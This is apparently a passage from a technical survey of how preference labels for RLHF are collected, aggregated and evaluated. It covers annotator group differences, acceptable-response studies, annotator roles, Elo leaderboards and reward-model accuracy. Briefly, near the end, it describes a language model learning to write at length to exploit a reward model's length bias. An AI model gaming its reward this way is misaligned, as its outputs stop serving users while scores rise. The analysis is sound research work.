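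Ali and colleagues also tested coarser scales. The reduction in toxicity was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. They made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail from existing ratings, and people might have answered differently on a shorter scale.

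In the comparisons between annotator groups, each group supplied the same number of ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

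These differences are hard to interpret because they also depend on how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had. If the judge's standard is closer to that of the White participants, models trained on the White participants' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Two human experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 responses, but this doesn't show which group's standard is closer to the judge's.

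Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group, so a model trained on one group's ratings still has to combine conflicting ratings. The paper's claim that men rated responses "18% less toxic" comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance.

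The study covers only prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as someone who votes Republican, so disagreement was probably higher than it would be for ordinary chatbot replies. The results also depended heavily on the training method. When the researchers trained on both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced it by 0.020.

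### When several responses are acceptable

Each of these rules can still produce a single winner even if people would accept several responses. For example, someone could reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied how often people accept several responses by asking 20 Malaysians to judge each response separately instead of choosing between them.

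The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more people. Picking one winner would discard the other acceptable responses. For example, all three people accepted a pragmatic answer about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about the language's place in national identity.

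The 79% may show only that people accepted most of what they read. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at this rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two such responses. The written justifications are better evidence that people saw merit in different answers, but the paper includes only a few of them.

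Chua and colleagues also found that response A won on 57 prompts and response B on 36, although people accepted B slightly more often overall. But 41% of prompts had a tie for first place. If the analysis gave ties to the response listed first, that would explain some of A's lead.

The study did not train a model, and an ordinary reward model doesn't discard the second-best response. It gives that response a slightly lower score. The loss comes mainly when the developer trains the language model on the scores. With the KL penalty used above, the best possible model gives a response y a probability proportional to

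π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.5. The trained model gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and 148 times as often when β = 0.1. A developer could therefore preserve more of the acceptable responses by using a larger β, though this would also preserve more of the bad ones.

### What the labels are for

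In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to combine labels depends on the annotators' role. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

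| Role | Who should label | How to combine the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | One answer, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | A majority answer can be justified |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | The share of people who give each answer |
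| Authority | A random or representative group | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

A majority vote can settle a question of fact, but it doesn't represent the range of views in a community. Suppose 101 annotators judge whether a route in Lisbon has steps, and each is right 60% of the time, independently. Their majority is right about 98% of the time, so the developer can safely ignore the minority. But if 60% of people like the route, a majority vote hides the 40% who don't.

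Coyne accepts high agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels when they are extending the designers' judgment or reporting facts, but there is no reason to expect agreement when they represent a population or exercise authority.

Majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because someone who loses one vote may win the next. This defence is weak for the wheelchair users in the Lisbon example, because the same 55% of annotators may outvote them on every travel question.

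Few preference corpora could support a claim that their annotators have authority. On Coyne's account, the annotators would need to be a random or representative group, and the designers would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions. If a moderator gives frequent targets of harassment extra seats on a jury, the jury isn't representative. The moderator can still defend it on the grounds that these people know more about harassment, but their labels would then be evidence.

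Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators and rule. For the travel plans, a single label for the better plan mixes accessibility with enjoyment. A developer could instead ask people with local knowledge whether each route is step-free, and ask a representative group which plan they would enjoy.

### Rankings built from votes

Leaderboards that rank models by human votes face the same choices. Many fit a Bradley-Terry model with one strength for each language model and present the results as Elo ratings. If a model wins a share w of its votes against another, its lead is

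400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)).

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. If 30% of voters choose at random, the win rate falls to 57% and the lead to 49 points. The ranking stays the same if these voters are spread evenly across the models.

Random voting can change a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to a common opponent 70% of the time and model B to the same opponent 65% of the time. A then leads the opponent by 147 Elo points and B leads it by 108, so A should rank first. If 40% of the people who judge A vote at random but everyone who judges B is careful, A's win rate drops to 62% and its lead to 85 points, which puts B first.

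Estimating each voter's reliability together with the models' strengths can correct this. Crowd-BT, for example, would ignore the random voters and return A to first place. But the site needs to recognise returning voters and collect enough votes from each.

Reliability estimates can also exaggerate the majority's taste, because a consistent minority looks like bad voters. If 60% of voters always choose the wordier of two models and 40% always choose the terser one, an ordinary ranking puts the wordier model 70 points ahead. Crowd-BT would reverse the minority's votes, and the lead would then have no upper limit.

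Close rankings depend on very few votes. If A beats B by 505 votes to 495, changing six votes puts B ahead. By Lee's formula, it would take about 105,000 independent judgments to tell reliably which of two such models people prefer. A group that always votes for B could cancel even a 53% win rate for A by supplying 5.7% of all the votes.

### Accuracy on held-out labels and the quality of the trained model

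Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference labels, but their goal is a better language model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting language model. Nobody has access to people's true scores, so they simulated them. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the source of "true" scores and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it.

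They then optimised a language model against each copy and measured

(gain in true score from using the copy) / (gain in true score from using the true reward model).

If training on the true scores raises a model's average from 2 to 6 and training on a copy raises it to 5, the ratio is 3/4.

The researchers optimised with best-of-n sampling, which generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75, but copies with similar accuracy did sometimes produce quite different language models.

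Training on the most accurate copy often did not produce the best language model. The score for this choice was the reciprocal of the resulting model's rank, so always getting the best model would give 1 and always getting the second best would give 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

The test set should also resemble the prompts people will give the language model. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics correlated with the result at 0.61, and accuracy on ordinary chat at 0.29. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated with results on mathematics at only 0.15.

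Wen and colleagues also asked whether a fixed number of comparisons should cover more prompts or more responses per prompt. More responses per prompt helped for best-of-n, though the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. The extra responses made no significant difference for PPO.

To explain why accuracy is not enough, the paper starts with a simple case in which the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, a gain of one point on the reward model is worth on average

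d = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

points of true score. Wen and colleagues relate d to accuracy numerically, but there is also an exact formula:

d = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14 and the angle is in radians. A reward model with 75% accuracy has d = 0.5, so half of the apparent improvement is real. At 83% accuracy, about three-quarters of it is.

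Many of the simulated reward models didn't follow this pattern. Heavy optimisation against the copies did almost no harm when the unflipped model supplied the true scores, but when the model with 15% of its labels flipped supplied them, the true score eventually fell for nearly every copy. The noise in the second case evidently depended on the responses.

Suppose two reward models are both right on 80% of pairs, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other mostly errs by favouring long responses. The second is more dangerous to train on, because a language model can easily learn to write at length. An annotator model that corrects a bias annotators share could therefore improve the trained model even if accuracy on their labels stays the same or falls.

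### Errors in the test labels

Held-out labels contain mistakes too. If a reward model picks the truly better response with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

a (1 − e) + (1 − a) e.

If 20% of labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. The noise reduces a ten-point difference to six points, and detecting the difference takes roughly three times as many test pairs.

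Random errors in the test labels lower the score of any reward model that does better than chance. Errors that the training and test annotators share can raise the score, because a reward model that learned them in training is marked correct for repeating them.

Unsettled preferences also limit how many labels a model can predict. In the small study that repeated comparisons after three days, one possible reading is that annotators had firm views on only 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. If so, even a perfect model would match just 68% of their labels. The shared models for PRISM and Community Alignment already predict about two-thirds. Those corpora have different prompts and annotators, so their limits may be higher, but there may be less room for improvement than there appears to be.

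Combining the test labels can hide disagreement that a model can't resolve. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. A test on individual labels can also hide poor performance for a group of annotators if it reports only an average. A reward model that matches 75% of the labels from 85% of annotators and 45% of those from the remaining 15% has an overall accuracy of 70.5%, although it does worse than chance for the smaller group.
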